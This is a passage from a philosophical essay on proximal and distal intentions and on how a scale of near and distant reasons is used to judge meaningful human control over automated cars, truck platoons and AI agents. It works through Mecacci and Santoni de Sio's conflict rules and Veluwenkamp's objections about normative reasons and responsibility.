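Most of the examples so far involve some planning, but much driving doesn't. Someone who signals out of habit acts intentionally, but it is unclear whether any intention is involved. Bumpus thinks that intentions belong with planning and reasoning about means, so that many spontaneous actions are intentional without involving an intention. George Botterill has asked whether everyday psychology has any clear place for proximal intentions.

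Bratman's position is in between. He rejected what he called the Simple View, on which a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do that very thing. Suppose a skilled player is playing two video games at once, one with each hand. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, so he sensibly tries for both. He hits one, and surely does so intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the other target, since he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't fulfil together, which would make his sensible strategy irrational. Bratman concluded that the player must have intended something, though not necessarily to hit the target he hit. This weaker claim is the Single Phenomenon View, which Bumpus also rejects.

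Mele and colleagues tested how people without philosophical training use the words. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed answers from 197 people in the first study and 231 in the second. Participants read short stories about everyday acts that took little or no thought, and the researchers reported eight of these stories. Each story contained one act that the researchers expected people to call intentional and one that they didn't. Participants rated statements about both acts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. In the first study, the statements said that the person "intended" the act or did it "intentionally". The second study replaced "intended" with "had an intention to do that right then" to make sure that people had the present moment in mind.

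Three of the stories are about drivers. Beth slams on her brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the seat. Filomena accelerates when the light turns green, unaware that her faulty engine is covering a cyclist in fumes. Greg signals out of habit at his usual turn and drives over an empty plastic bag that he has noticed but doesn't care about. The average ratings were as follows.

| Act | Intended (study 1) | Intentionally (study 1) | Had an intention right then (study 2) | Intentionally (study 2) |
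|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth brakes | 5.94 | 6.32 | 5.76 | 6.07 |
| Beth makes her lunch fall | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Filomena presses the accelerator | 6.45 | 6.53 | 5.90 | 6.07 |
| Filomena releases fumes | 1.72 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| Greg signals | 6.07 | 5.97 | 5.62 | 5.60 |
| Greg drives over the bag | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.33 |

In every story, participants' average judgements about whether the act was intentional agreed with their judgements about whether the person had an intention. Only between 1 and 6 per cent of individual responses affirmed one and denied the other. Participants attributed an intention even to Greg, who signalled out of habit.

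The case of Greg's plastic bag is the exception to the clear verdicts. The average ratings were just above neutral and the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on a 7-point scale. Like the pumper who was only doing his job, Greg foresees an effect and is indifferent to it. Ordinary speakers appear to find the case about as difficult as philosophers do.

These results count against the idea that everyday thinking has no room for proximal intentions. They don't show that anyone actually had such an intention, and Mele and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The study is also limited because each participant judged all the stories, and may have noticed the pattern and answered accordingly. The researchers decided to leave some of the statements out of the analysis only after collecting the data, and the sample came from a single country. Many English speakers may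 also treat "did it intentionally" and "intended to do it" as synonymous, in which case we would expect their judgments about the two to agree closely whether or not Bumpus is right.

### Libet's experiments

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to watch a fast clock, flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, and report when they had first become aware of wanting to. Brain activity began to build up about half a second before the movement, but the reported awareness came only about a fifth of a second before it, and many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Mele holds that the experiments bear only on proximal intentions. When the participants agreed to take part, they formed a distal intention to flex at some point in the session, which Libet did not measure. They then only had to pick a moment, with no reason to prefer one over another.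 A finding about such picks can't simply be extended to a decision, reached after weighing reasons, to do something next week. Marcela Herdova doubts that the experiments involve even proximal intentions, because she thinks the states Mele has in mind share too few functions with clear examples of them. The participants may have had only an intention to follow the instructions. Mele and colleagues included two stories about laboratory tasks of this kind in their studies, and people readily credited both characters with an intention to press the key at that moment (5.84 and 5.94 in the second study), although the stories didn't fully convey how spontaneous the real participants are supposed to be. Mele and colleagues take this as some evidence that Herdova's standard is unusually demanding, but leave it to neuroscience to establish whether the intentions are present. In her reply to Mele,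 *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, Herdova insists that intentions do more than trigger actions and that other states can also trigger some intentional actions. If she is right about the experiments, they concern neither kind of intention, and even less follows from them about free will than Mele supposed.

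## How are near and distant intentions used to judge who controls an automated car?

Bratman, Mele and Pacherie applied the distinction between near and distant intentions to people's own actions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use it to examine how people's reasons relate to the behaviour of a car that partly drives itself, ranking those reasons by how close they are to what the car does. The ranking gives designers a way to list and compare the relevant reasons, which the tracking condition alone does not provide. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that if designers pick from a vaguely defined set of reasons, their choices may well be arbitrary and morally dubious. They also treat tracking as a matter of degree, so one car can be under more human control than another.

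### Michon's three levels

In his 1985 model, the traffic psychologist John Michon split driving into strategic planning (where to go and by which road), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and operational control (steering, braking and accelerating). Each level coordinates and limits the one below it. A driver who has decided to go home by the motorway has ruled out some turnings, and once she starts to overtake, she has little choice about how to steer, brake and accelerate.

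Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this model to define a system as being under someone's control to the extent that its behaviour responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. The problem is that responding to any one of these is enough. A woman who types in her address and falls asleep controls the car all the way home under this definition, because it responds to her plan, even though she may have no idea how it turns that plan into driving. If everyone believes she is in control, nobody will look for the points at which the car might do something she would never have agreed to.

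The definition also fits machines as well as it fits people. If the software's commands turn the wheels, the software has operational control in just the sense in which a driver has it. An engineer may not mind. But only people can answer for a crash, so a definition that treats human and artificial controllers alike allows a car to be fully controlled while nobody is responsible for it. (In fairness to Michon, he was describing what drivers do, and the definition is one that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio constructed from his description.)

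### From driving tasks to a scale of reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio still keep Michon's layers because they match the philosophers' distinction between distal and proximal intentions fairly well. Strategic tasks correspond to distal intentions, and both Michon and Bratman speak of plans at this level. Operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions, and manoeuvres fall somewhere in between. Michon has three classes and the philosophers have two, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't see this as a problem because they think both divide a continuous range.

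The match between types of intention and the levels in Michon's model is rougher than this suggests. Mele would class a driver's intention to overtake a lorry now as proximal, although overtaking is tactical in Michon's model. Pacherie would put the small movements of the driver's hands below the proximal level. On a continuous scale these differences matter little, as long as everyone agrees on the order.

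Michon's model covers only one driver's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio go beyond this by drawing on Joseph Raz, who suggested in 1975 that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, because they coordinate and structure more immediate intentions much as plans do. For example, someone may brake at a crossing because the law gives pedestrians priority. "Because of the law" is then as good an answer to "Why?" as "to let that man cross".

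Because the scale includes norms, it also includes the people behind them. Legislators wrote the priority rule, engineers laid out the crossing, and the manufacturer decided how the car should react to it. They are all far from the car, but it can track both their reasons and the driver's. A company, a society or a state can also be a controller in this way. The scale runs roughly as follows, from the nearest reasons to the most distant.

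| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal intention | Steer right now | Driver |
| Manoeuvre | Overtake the van | Driver |
| Plan | Get home safely | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | Give way at crossings | Legislators and regulators |
| Value | Protect life on the roads | Society |

The right-hand column shows only what is typical, since drivers have values too. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) drew on interviews with experts and found a link between the type of reason and how close the people concerned are to the driving, which it takes as support for the scale. Other researchers have used the levels to define what counts as tracking in a particular case. According to *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), if a driver has a reason to change lanes smoothly,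 the car should do so in a way that she considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that a car may respond mainly to the driver's proximal reasons or to the distal reasons of people further up the chain, depending on its design.

### What proximity measures

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, how close an intention is to an action depends on time and complexity. An intention to brake comes just before the braking or accompanies it, while a plan to go home may be hours old. The plan also contains simpler intentions, such as taking a certain road, and these contain still simpler ones, down to each turn and change of speed. An intention to brake typically contains none. A complex reason, such as the plan to go home, explains and affects the car's behaviour only through simpler ones.

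People often have a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, a train passenger may plan to be in a certain town by noon but have no intentions about the train's speed, which she couldn't control anyway. A passenger in a highly automated car is in much the same position.

With machines, even the most proximal intention may come long before the behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth who steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars, with a delay of around 14 minutes. The same delay applies to everything else she wants the vehicle to do. Suppose that, without it, her intention to steer would come one second before the vehicle's movement and her plan for the day's survey six hours before. With the delay, the intention comes 14 minutes and one second before the movement and the plan six hours and 14 minutes before, so the intention is still nearer. A constant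 delay doesn't affect the scale because it leaves the order of the reasons unchanged, and only their order counts.

The delay affects whether the operator on Earth can avoid a crater less than 14 minutes ahead. The argument also depends on the delay being the same for everyone. An astronaut standing next to the vehicle might plan the whole afternoon ten minutes before it moves. Her plan would be closer in time to the movement than the command from Earth, even though her plan is far more complex.

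### Two rules for settling conflicts

A car could use the ranking to decide what to do when people's reasons conflict. As an example, and with technology that they admit is still imaginary, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a procedure with two rules:

1. Exclude any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and allow all the others.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

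In an example used to test the idea, Lucy is driving home in dense fog on a winter night. Her car has an autopilot, but she is a little afraid of technology and takes the wheel herself. Something beeps, and the car cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck on the road. Once past it, Lucy slows down and pulls over to see what has happened.

At the start, Lucy's intention to drive doesn't conflict with her plan to get home safely, so the car lets her drive. A regulation against manual driving would have changed this, because it would have been more distal than any of Lucy's reasons and would have conflicted with her intention. Near the alley, she intends to go straight on, but because of the wreck, this would defeat her plan to get home safely, so rule 1 excludes that intention. The most proximal reason left is the plan itself, and the car acts on it. When she decides to pull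 over, her decision doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car obeys her again.

Lucy never noticed a conflict, because her intention clashed with her plan only in light of a fact that the car had detected and she hadn't. A car therefore has to track facts well before it can rank reasons well. It also has to work out its own manoeuvres, since a plan to "get home safely" doesn't specify which way to swerve. And someone has to define "conflict", which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't do. Pulling over makes Lucy late, so it might conflict with a plan to be home by ten, but not with a plan to get home safely.

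### A case with four reasons

In Lucy's case there is only one conflict at a time. Suppose instead that a driver on the motorway has four reasons in play. It is a quarter past five, and she is 80 kilometres from the sports ground where she has to collect her son. From the nearest reason to the most distant:

- She intends to turn into the service area she has just reached and buy a coffee.
- She plans to be at the sports ground by six.
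- She has a policy of never letting the battery fall below a fifth.
- The law limits her to 100 kilometres an hour.

She would have to average about 107 kilometres an hour to arrive by six, so her plan conflicts with the speed limit. Stopping for coffee would make her even later, so that conflicts with her plan. The battery is nearly full and causes no conflict.

| Reason | Rules as written | If excluded reasons no longer count |
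|---|---|---|
| Buy a coffee now | Excluded by the plan | Allowed, so the car stops |
| Arrive by six | Excluded by the speed limit | Excluded by the speed limit |
| Keep the battery above a fifth | Allowed, so the car responds to this | Allowed |
| Keep to the speed limit | Allowed | Allowed |

Taken literally, the rules make the car skip the coffee stop to meet an arrival time it has already ruled out, which no one would want. It would be better for the car to consider the most distal reasons first and let a reason exclude others only if it has not been excluded itself. The car would then accept the speed limit and the battery policy, reject the plan, and test the coffee stop only against the two reasons it had accepted, so the driver would get her coffee.

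Bratman says people must reconsider a plan they believe to be impossible, so arguably she ought to drop hers, and it would then no longer exclude anything. But she may not have worked out that the plan is impossible, and the car would then have to treat it as void before she does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as a simple example, and both readings give the same result in Lucy's case.

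### Distance is not importance

Neither reading depends on whether the more distal reason is a good one. Suppose a delivery company tells its drivers never to stop between depots, in a country where the law doesn't oblige anyone to help a stranger. One of its drivers sees an injured cyclist in a ditch and intends to brake. Her intention is proximal and the company's instruction is more distal, so a van that followed the rules would drive on, even though braking might save the cyclist's life and the instruction is callous at best. Starting from the distal end doesn't help, because no law rules out the instruction. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's companion to Lucy's case, the car makes an unwilling driver, John, obey a legal duty to stop at an accident. Readers who approve probably do so mainly because the duty is a good one, rather than because it is distal.

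Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that their two rules seem to put safety ahead of individual freedom, by giving priority to society's rules. They don't claim that distal reasons are better, and say that a different policy could favour some proximal reasons and leave users more control. In their view, which reasons a car should track is a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, call the choice of people and reasons "a societal process of normative decision making", and think that it shouldn't be standardised once and for all. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that both proximal and distal reasons can either merely move someone to act or really count in favour of the action, so a reason's distance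 doesn't show which it does.

This is a good answer to the charge of confusing distance with importance, but it also limits what the scale can do. People can use the scale to state a policy, such as that no company instruction outranks a driver's intention to stop for someone who is hurt, and to check whose reasons they have left out. They need some other way to judge whether the policy is good.

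### When time and complexity disagree

Ranking two reasons by time can also give the opposite order to ranking them by complexity. Suppose a driver tells her car at breakfast to take the left fork at the mill on the way home. When she reaches the mill nine hours later, she thinks of a better plan, which is to take the right fork, collect a neighbour, drop her at the station, buy bread and be back before the babysitter has to leave. The instruction is older, but the new plan is more complex. Under the two rules, the car goes left if the older reason counts as more distal, and right if the more complex one does.

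Mecacci and Santoni de Sio at one point describe the scale as a two-dimensional space. That seems accurate, but points in a two-dimensional space have no single order without a rule for combining the dimensions. Later descriptions don't include one. Santoni de Sio and colleagues mention distance in time and space along with complexity, and Baum and colleagues mention temporal and semantic distance.

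Perhaps complexity should decide the order of reasons, because complex reasons work only through simpler ones. "Stop at a red light" would then be distal, however short it is, because it normally stops a car through a driver's intention to brake. But if the makers of an automated car program the rule into it, the rule acts on the brakes with no driver's intention in between, and is about as close to the car's behaviour as a driver's foot would be. The order of reasons may therefore depend on how the makers build the car, so designers can't simply read it off a chart before they begin. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do say that proximity isn't an absolute value and that they mainly want to give an idea of how reasons relate to one another. A rough order is good enough for that purpose, but not for the two rules, at least where the dimensions give different orders.

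### Can a driver intend what her car does?

The scale relates people's intentions to a machine's behaviour, but the theories behind it are mostly about what people intend to do themselves. Annette Baier wrote in 1976 that a person's intentions must concern her own future actions. If that is right, Lucy can intend to steer, but she can't intend that the car swerve. In *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, Ferrero (2013) calls this requirement the own action condition. He lists about a dozen defenders, including Searle, and argues against it.

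Ferrero separates an intention's goal from what has to happen for a person to carry it out. A person can carry out an intention only by using their own abilities, so its success has to start with them. But the goal doesn't have to be their own action. It can be a remote effect of what they do, a result of their holding back, or something another person does. Suppose you intend to be at a party tonight and don't care how you get there, so it would be fine if someone took you while you were asleep. You will probably drive, but only as a means of getting there. For someone who wants to show off a new car and otherwise has no interest in being at the party, the driving is part of the goal.

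A passenger who doesn't mind how she gets home is like the guest who could arrive asleep. Lucy insists on driving, so she may be more like the owner of the new car. If so, the swerve serves her plan to get home safely but interrupts her plan to drive herself there, and the car would need information about which plan matters more to her.

Ferrero also thinks that a person can achieve a goal just by watching events unfold favourably, provided she is able and ready to correct them. A driver at Level 2 has almost the same role, but drivers find it difficult to remain able and ready to intervene.

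His examples involve other people and the natural course of events, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to machines. He treats another person's action as a separate course of conduct, guided by that person's own intention. Using cruise control is surely part of the driver's own conduct, as using the steering wheel is. A car that drives itself through traffic is more like a chauffeur, except that it may have no intentions for her to rely on.

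Defenders of the condition can say that "she intends that the car take her home" is short for "she intends to do what it takes to make the car take her home", such as switching it on. A car can track that intention too. On this reading, she has no proximal intentions about the separate turns and stops, since she does nothing to bring each of them about. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio already accept that passengers often have no such intentions, so their scale can be used whichever side is right. A weaker condition, that people can intend only what they believe they can control, might be a bigger problem for the scale. In identical cars, a confident driver could then have an intention for the car to track while a timid one had none, and the confident driver would seem to have more control only because she believed she had it.

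### More automation, more human control

A Level 2 car responds very well to the driver's proximal reasons. When a competent driver steers right, it goes right, and when she touches the wheel or the pedals, she regains direct control. A vintage car also responds to the wheel, but this isn't enough for a car that also drives by itself. A driver can stop steering and still have the distal intention of arriving safely, and the car must then either carry out that intention or detect that nobody is doing so. The Tesla in the 2016 crash did neither. As Baum and colleagues put it, proximal tracking can be "impeccable" while distal tracking fails.

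A car would need better automation to respond to plans as reliably as today's cars respond to the pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more human control, and that more automation can increase human control as long as it makes the car respond better to the relevant human reasons.

"Control" here means a fit between behaviour and reasons, so this is less paradoxical than it sounds. Someone who thinks control means having her hands on the wheel will say that the passenger has given up control in return for good service. The proviso also matters a great deal, because better automation could equally serve reasons that nobody on the road shares. Better tracking may also weaken tracing, because a car that responds to the reasons of its driver, its maker and the legislature is harder to understand than one that responds to the pedals.

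An obvious objection is that machines can't recognise people's reasons or see when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the whole sociotechnical system has to be responsive, and that people within it or clever design can supply what the machine lacks. This reply works for tracking in general but less well for the two rules, because something has to compare the reasons when they conflict. If designers make every comparison in advance, the car can handle only the conflicts they foresaw. The objection has also weakened somewhat since 2020. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes a way to test whether vision-language models, which process images together with text, change their driving decisions systematically in response to reasons people state explicitly. It cites earlier work in which a car chooses the path that best reflects the reasons of specified people.

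### Truck platoons and connected roads

In a truck platoon, the trucks behind follow the leader automatically, close enough to save fuel. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) applied the distinction between near and distant intentions to platoons before the full argument about cars appeared. In the paper's story, a lead driver must take cargo from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to take the next one, but tells nobody because he fears losing face. Some of the drivers behind him notice, grab the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others follow him into a provincial town, where the trucks get stuck.

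The platoon tracked the lead driver's proximal and distal reasons. The trucks behind him responded to their own drivers' manual inputs but not to those drivers' plan to reach Rotterdam. Calvert and colleagues therefore think that even the drivers who got off in time weren't in meaningful control, because their trucks would have gone the wrong way if they had been a little slower. The drivers' proximal reasons also had less influence than it seems, since the trucks drive 0.3 seconds apart, too close for anyone to react in an emergency. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the lead driver should control a truck only while his reasons are compatible with those of the driver inside it. In their example, the trucks would then have taken the correct exit by themselves. The distinction between proximal and distal reasons contributes little to this proposal, though, because they class both the plan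 to skip an exit and the plan to reach a destination as distal, and choose between them by who is sitting in the truck.

Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, extend the scale to the vehicles and infrastructure through which people's reasons affect traffic. They place vehicle legislation and road design towards the distal end, and traffic signals and driver-assistance functions towards the proximal end. They also describe how control can improve over time. After a near miss, a driver or the car's software may learn to keep a larger gap, which they call implicit proximal updating. In explicit distal updating, someone further removed from the driving makes a deliberate change. Tesla, for example, used to allow video games on the central screen while the car was moving, but blocked this after the American road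 safety regulator opened an investigation in 2021.

Calvert and colleagues admit that the position of some components on the scale is debatable, but say that the exact position isn't critical to the components' role. That is fair as long as the scale is used as a checklist of what can influence a car. But if a car settles conflicts by the two rules, a reason's position determines whether it takes priority, and somebody has to set that position before the car goes on the road.

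## Should a system follow what people intend or what they have good reason to do?

The proximity scale ranks intentions, plans and norms as reasons, but Veluwenkamp (2022) objects in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that, strictly speaking, none of them is a reason. A driver who intends to steer right usually has a reason to, such as her exit coming up, but the intention isn't that reason. Intentions and reasons can also conflict, because people plan things they have good reason not to do. A designer therefore needs to know which the car should follow.

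Other writers use "reasons" just as loosely. Calvert and colleagues, in their article on truck platoons, use it to mean anything that can motivate and explain behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that a system under control varies with human "patterns of (moral) reasoning", but people can reason badly. The ambiguity has persisted despite the criticism. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking both as executing "human moral intentions" and as responding to moral reasons, and *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* describes it as alignment with "human values and intentions".

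In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) defends using "reason" loosely, as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, because he thinks this keeps the theory flexible enough for many kinds of design. The loose usage causes no problem when all of these support the same action, but when a driver intends to do something there is good reason not to do, the car can't follow both the intention and the reason.

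### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Veluwenkamp follows Davidson in treating motivating reasons as mental states made up of a belief and a desire. He follows most philosophers in treating normative reasons as facts. For example, if your grandmother is ill, that is a reason to visit her, even if you don't know she is ill.

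In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it is going to rain and doesn't want to get wet. That is her motivating reason. If it doesn't rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. According to Veluwenkamp, she can be mistaken about the weather or about what the weather gives her reason to do. His illustration of the second kind of mistake is a little off. If Alida doesn't see that coming rain is a reason to take an umbrella, she has a normative reason but no motivating reason, which is the reverse of what he wants to show. A better example would be Alida taking the umbrella because it is the thirteenth of the month. She is right about the date but wrong to think it is a reason to take an umbrella. The difference is important for machines because a better sensor can correct a mistake about the weather but not a mistake about what counts as a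 reason.

Veluwenkamp argues that both motivating and normative reasons can be proximal or distal, so normative reasons are not limited to distal ones such as laws and values. Suppose the driver on her way to the sports ground pulls out to overtake because she believes the next lane is empty, but there is a motorcycle in her blind spot. Her belief gives her a proximal motivating reason to pull out, and the motorcycle is a proximal normative reason not to. She also plans to arrive at six because she believes training ends then. If the coach has moved the finish to half past five, she has a distal normative reason to set off earlier but no motive to do so. Legislators can be mistaken too, for instance if they base a speed limit on a faulty survey.

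Reason internalists would resist such a sharp division because they think normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp points out that many people find this hard to accept in moral cases, because it seems to imply that a villain has no reason to reform unless he already has some motivation to. Some internalists avoid this result by saying that everyone would have the same motivations under ideal conditions. But then a system should track those ideal motivations, and tracking people's actual ones would still be a mistake. An internalist who accepts that the villain may have no reason to reform can escape this criticism. Error theorists, who deny that normative reasons exist, would have to conclude that no system could track them.

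### The argument from addiction

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the idea gets much of its appeal from guidance control and similar theories of responsibility. These theories explain why some people are not in control of what they do. For example, a woman addicted to a drug has good reasons to stop taking it, since she would have a better life and more friends, and she could get a job. She lacks control because her irresistible craving prevents her from acting on any of these reasons.

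But she does act on motivating reasons, since she wants a temporary high and believes that the drug will give her one. A person under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, both would have control. Veluwenkamp concludes that theories of this kind must be about normative reasons, although he grants that Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin are more explicit about this than Fischer and Ravizza. If the theory of meaningful human control is to draw its plausibility from these theories, it must be about normative reasons too.

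This is a convincing reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but their test concerns what a person is able to respond to. A man who could stop after two glasses of wine but has a third is in control of what he drinks, even though he ignores a good reason to stop. If control required acting on good reasons, nobody would be responsible for acting badly. Tracking seems to require more than the ability to respond, because the system's behaviour has to vary with the reasons. If a system had to do what there is good reason to do, no one could be in meaningful control of a system that did wrong.

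When a commander uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, which fits the motivating reading. On a strict normative reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition, so she would seem to have less control over an attack that she planned and wanted. The normative reading is more plausible if it requires only that the commander and her weapon, taken together, be able to respond to good reasons. They meet this requirement because she could have recognised that the attack was unlawful and called it off.

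### Does the argument carry over to machines?

In a person, the same mind recognises a reason and acts on it, but a sociotechnical system can divide these tasks. The steering and brakes of an old car respond only to the driver's hands and feet, and therefore only to what motivates her. The driver sees a cyclist and recognises him as a reason to slow down. Car and driver together respond to normative reasons, although the car alone does not. The argument from addiction therefore applies to the whole system, and it doesn't follow that every machine within it must track normative reasons.

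Veluwenkamp goes further in his advice to designers. He criticises Steven Umbrello's proposal that a smart heating system should vary with its owner's moral reasoning, because she may reason badly, and argues that it should vary with what she actually has good reason to do. But a heating system that simply obeys a competent owner could also pass the test, as long as she can notice a bad setting and change it. In a partly automated car, there may be no time for anyone to notice a problem. If the driver has looked away, the car has to respond to the truck ahead, because nothing else in the system will. How much a machine must respond to good reasons on its own therefore depends on what the people around it can still do.

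Some also dispute whether machines can respond to reasons at all. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) contends that systems built to maximise an objective can only mimic responsiveness to norms. Similarly, a courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness is testifying. On this view, a system governed by norms must be able to keep certain boundaries fixed and stop when something threatens them.

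Tracking doesn't require anything so demanding. *Meaningful human control* (2021) still compares tracking to a thermometer. The machine doesn't have to be capable of responsibility, because people carry it. But the claim about fixed boundaries could matter in practice. If a car would break any rule to save enough time, it doesn't track a reason that no amount of saved time could outweigh.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that weak responsiveness is enough for both people and machines, and that current language models arguably already have some. In one of its examples, a reader must be helpful, honest and harmless about a friend's mediocre novel. The paper claims that no exact algorithm can handle such a demand unless the model can track human reasons, which it takes to mean what users want. But what users want is a motivating reason. Even if a model detects that the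 novelist hopes for praise, that doesn't show that it can respond to the reasons for and against giving it.

### Reasons that everyone shares

Veluwenkamp's second argument is that if tracking does concern normative reasons, it may be unable to help identify who is responsible, which is one of the purposes its supporters have given it.

The argument relies on Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason makes essential reference to the person who has it. If a man has reason to visit a woman because she is his mother, a stranger doesn't have that reason. If his reason is only that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have just as strong a reason to visit anyone else if that would produce as much happiness. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, but some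 deontologists think that each person has a reason not to steal, even if her theft would prevent several thefts by others.

Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a sociotechnical system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.

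He concludes that the theory is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. Strictly, this follows from the claims about tracking alone. The demand that an account identify the responsible person explains why it would matter if tracking couldn't help to do so.

That demand follows from the purpose of meaningful human control, which people called for because they feared responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp separates the worry that nobody suitable is responsible from the worry that we can't tell who is. So many people can work on a system, or its learning can be so opaque, that nobody can identify the responsible person even though she exists. Suppose a drone counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it killed someone unjustly, we couldn't tell from that definition who should answer for the death.

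One could reply that control has different purposes in different settings. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which is about authorship with generative AI, cites earlier work by Davidovic for the view that the requirements for control depend on its purpose. Someone who makes pictures with a machine may want enough control to count as their author, while a road authority may care mostly about preventing deaths. Baum and colleagues think the task is better described as closing a control gap, by which they mean building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp anticipates part of this reply, noting that people who don't believe in responsibility gaps can still ask whether the right person has control and whether we know who she is. His demand seems reasonable for the theory as a whole, but the theory also contains the tracing condition, which might meet the demand without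 tracking.

Veluwenkamp relies on supporters of the theory for the claim that tracking helps to attribute responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying the people who hold the reasons makes it possible to determine who is or could be in control, and to what extent. Calvert and colleagues say that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp sees why the idea is attractive, since it connects people to a machine's behaviour without requiring a direct causal link. But the passages show only that some supporters believe the claim, and Calvert and colleagues write about intentions, which he thinks a system shouldn't track.

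Some cases also count against the idea. A car that brakes for a pedestrian is responding to his reasons, among other people's, but he isn't responsible if it brakes so hard that the van behind runs into it. The hospital shuttle that braked only for reflective vests did not track the relevant reasons, but its manager was still responsible.

The remaining premise is that shared reasons can't show who is responsible. Suppose utilitarianism is true and a child runs into the road. The child's safety gives the driver, the designer and the regulator the same reason to make the car stop. If the car stops, it has responded to a reason all three have, so its behaviour doesn't link it to any one of them in particular. Motivating reasons don't have this problem, because they are mental states, and a mental state always belongs to somebody.

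A utilitarian could object that the same concern for the child gives the three people different things to do, because the driver can brake, the designer could have fitted a better sensor, and the regulator could have insisted on one. This is true, and Veluwenkamp says only that people share a neutral reason when they are in the same circumstances. But distinguishing the three by what each of them knew and could have done is much closer to tracing than to tracking, so the objection supports his premise. The problem isn't limited to utilitarians, since many of their opponents accept that many reasons are agent-neutral, and the reasons for driving carefully are probably among them.

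### Three ways forward

Veluwenkamp offers supporters of the theory three options. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks this has a serious drawback, because many moral theories include some form of consequentialism, and many people who aren't philosophers accept one. Still, he observes that many people in this debate already write as if reasons were agent-relative, so they may not mind.

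Defenders of the theory could instead say that tracking concerns motivating reasons. The theory would then be compatible with any view about neutral reasons, but because of the argument from addiction, they could no longer use theories of individual responsibility to support it and would need another justification.

He prefers to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then only require a system to respond to the relevant normative reasons and the relevant facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. This gives the right answer about the shuttle, but the proximity scale could no longer be used to identify responsible people by finding out whose reasons a car responds to, which was one of its attractions. Tracing also wasn't designed to assign responsibility alone. It requires at least one person with the right understanding, but doesn't settle how to divide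 responsibility when several people have it.

### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues have since accepted that tracking concerns normative reasons and proposed a way for it to still help assign responsibility. They argue that the relevant reasons belong to a particular person because of the roles she occupies.

Baum and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. She has instructed it in advance to keep unpublished work confidential and protect time for her students. Her reasons for wanting this come from her being a member of her institution and the supervisor of these particular students. The paper draws on Michael Hardimon's account of role obligations, which come with a position in a social structure and are neither freely chosen nor wholly independent of the person's acceptance. Even if confidentiality ultimately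 rests on reasons that everyone shares, it enters the agent's instructions through her position, which makes the reasons "agent-relative by construction". If the agent tracks them, it tracks her reasons, and she is answerable for what it does.

A consequentialist might say that a role is only a convenient way of distributing work, and that everyone has reason to want the students looked after. Baum and colleagues can accept this, because knowing whose job it was to look after a neglected student is enough to know who should answer for the neglect. But then responsibility depends mostly on the role, and the agent's tracking of a certain reason adds rather little.

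Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their reply restricts the theory to cases where someone's role supplies the reasons the system tracks. This leaves out reasons people have regardless of role, such as the reason to stop for an injured cyclist in a ditch. It also seems to leave out a passenger in a driverless taxi, who has reason to care about the people outside but no special duty to watch over them. The company that runs the taxi may have such a duty, but then the company's role, rather than the passenger's, would have to supply the reasons.

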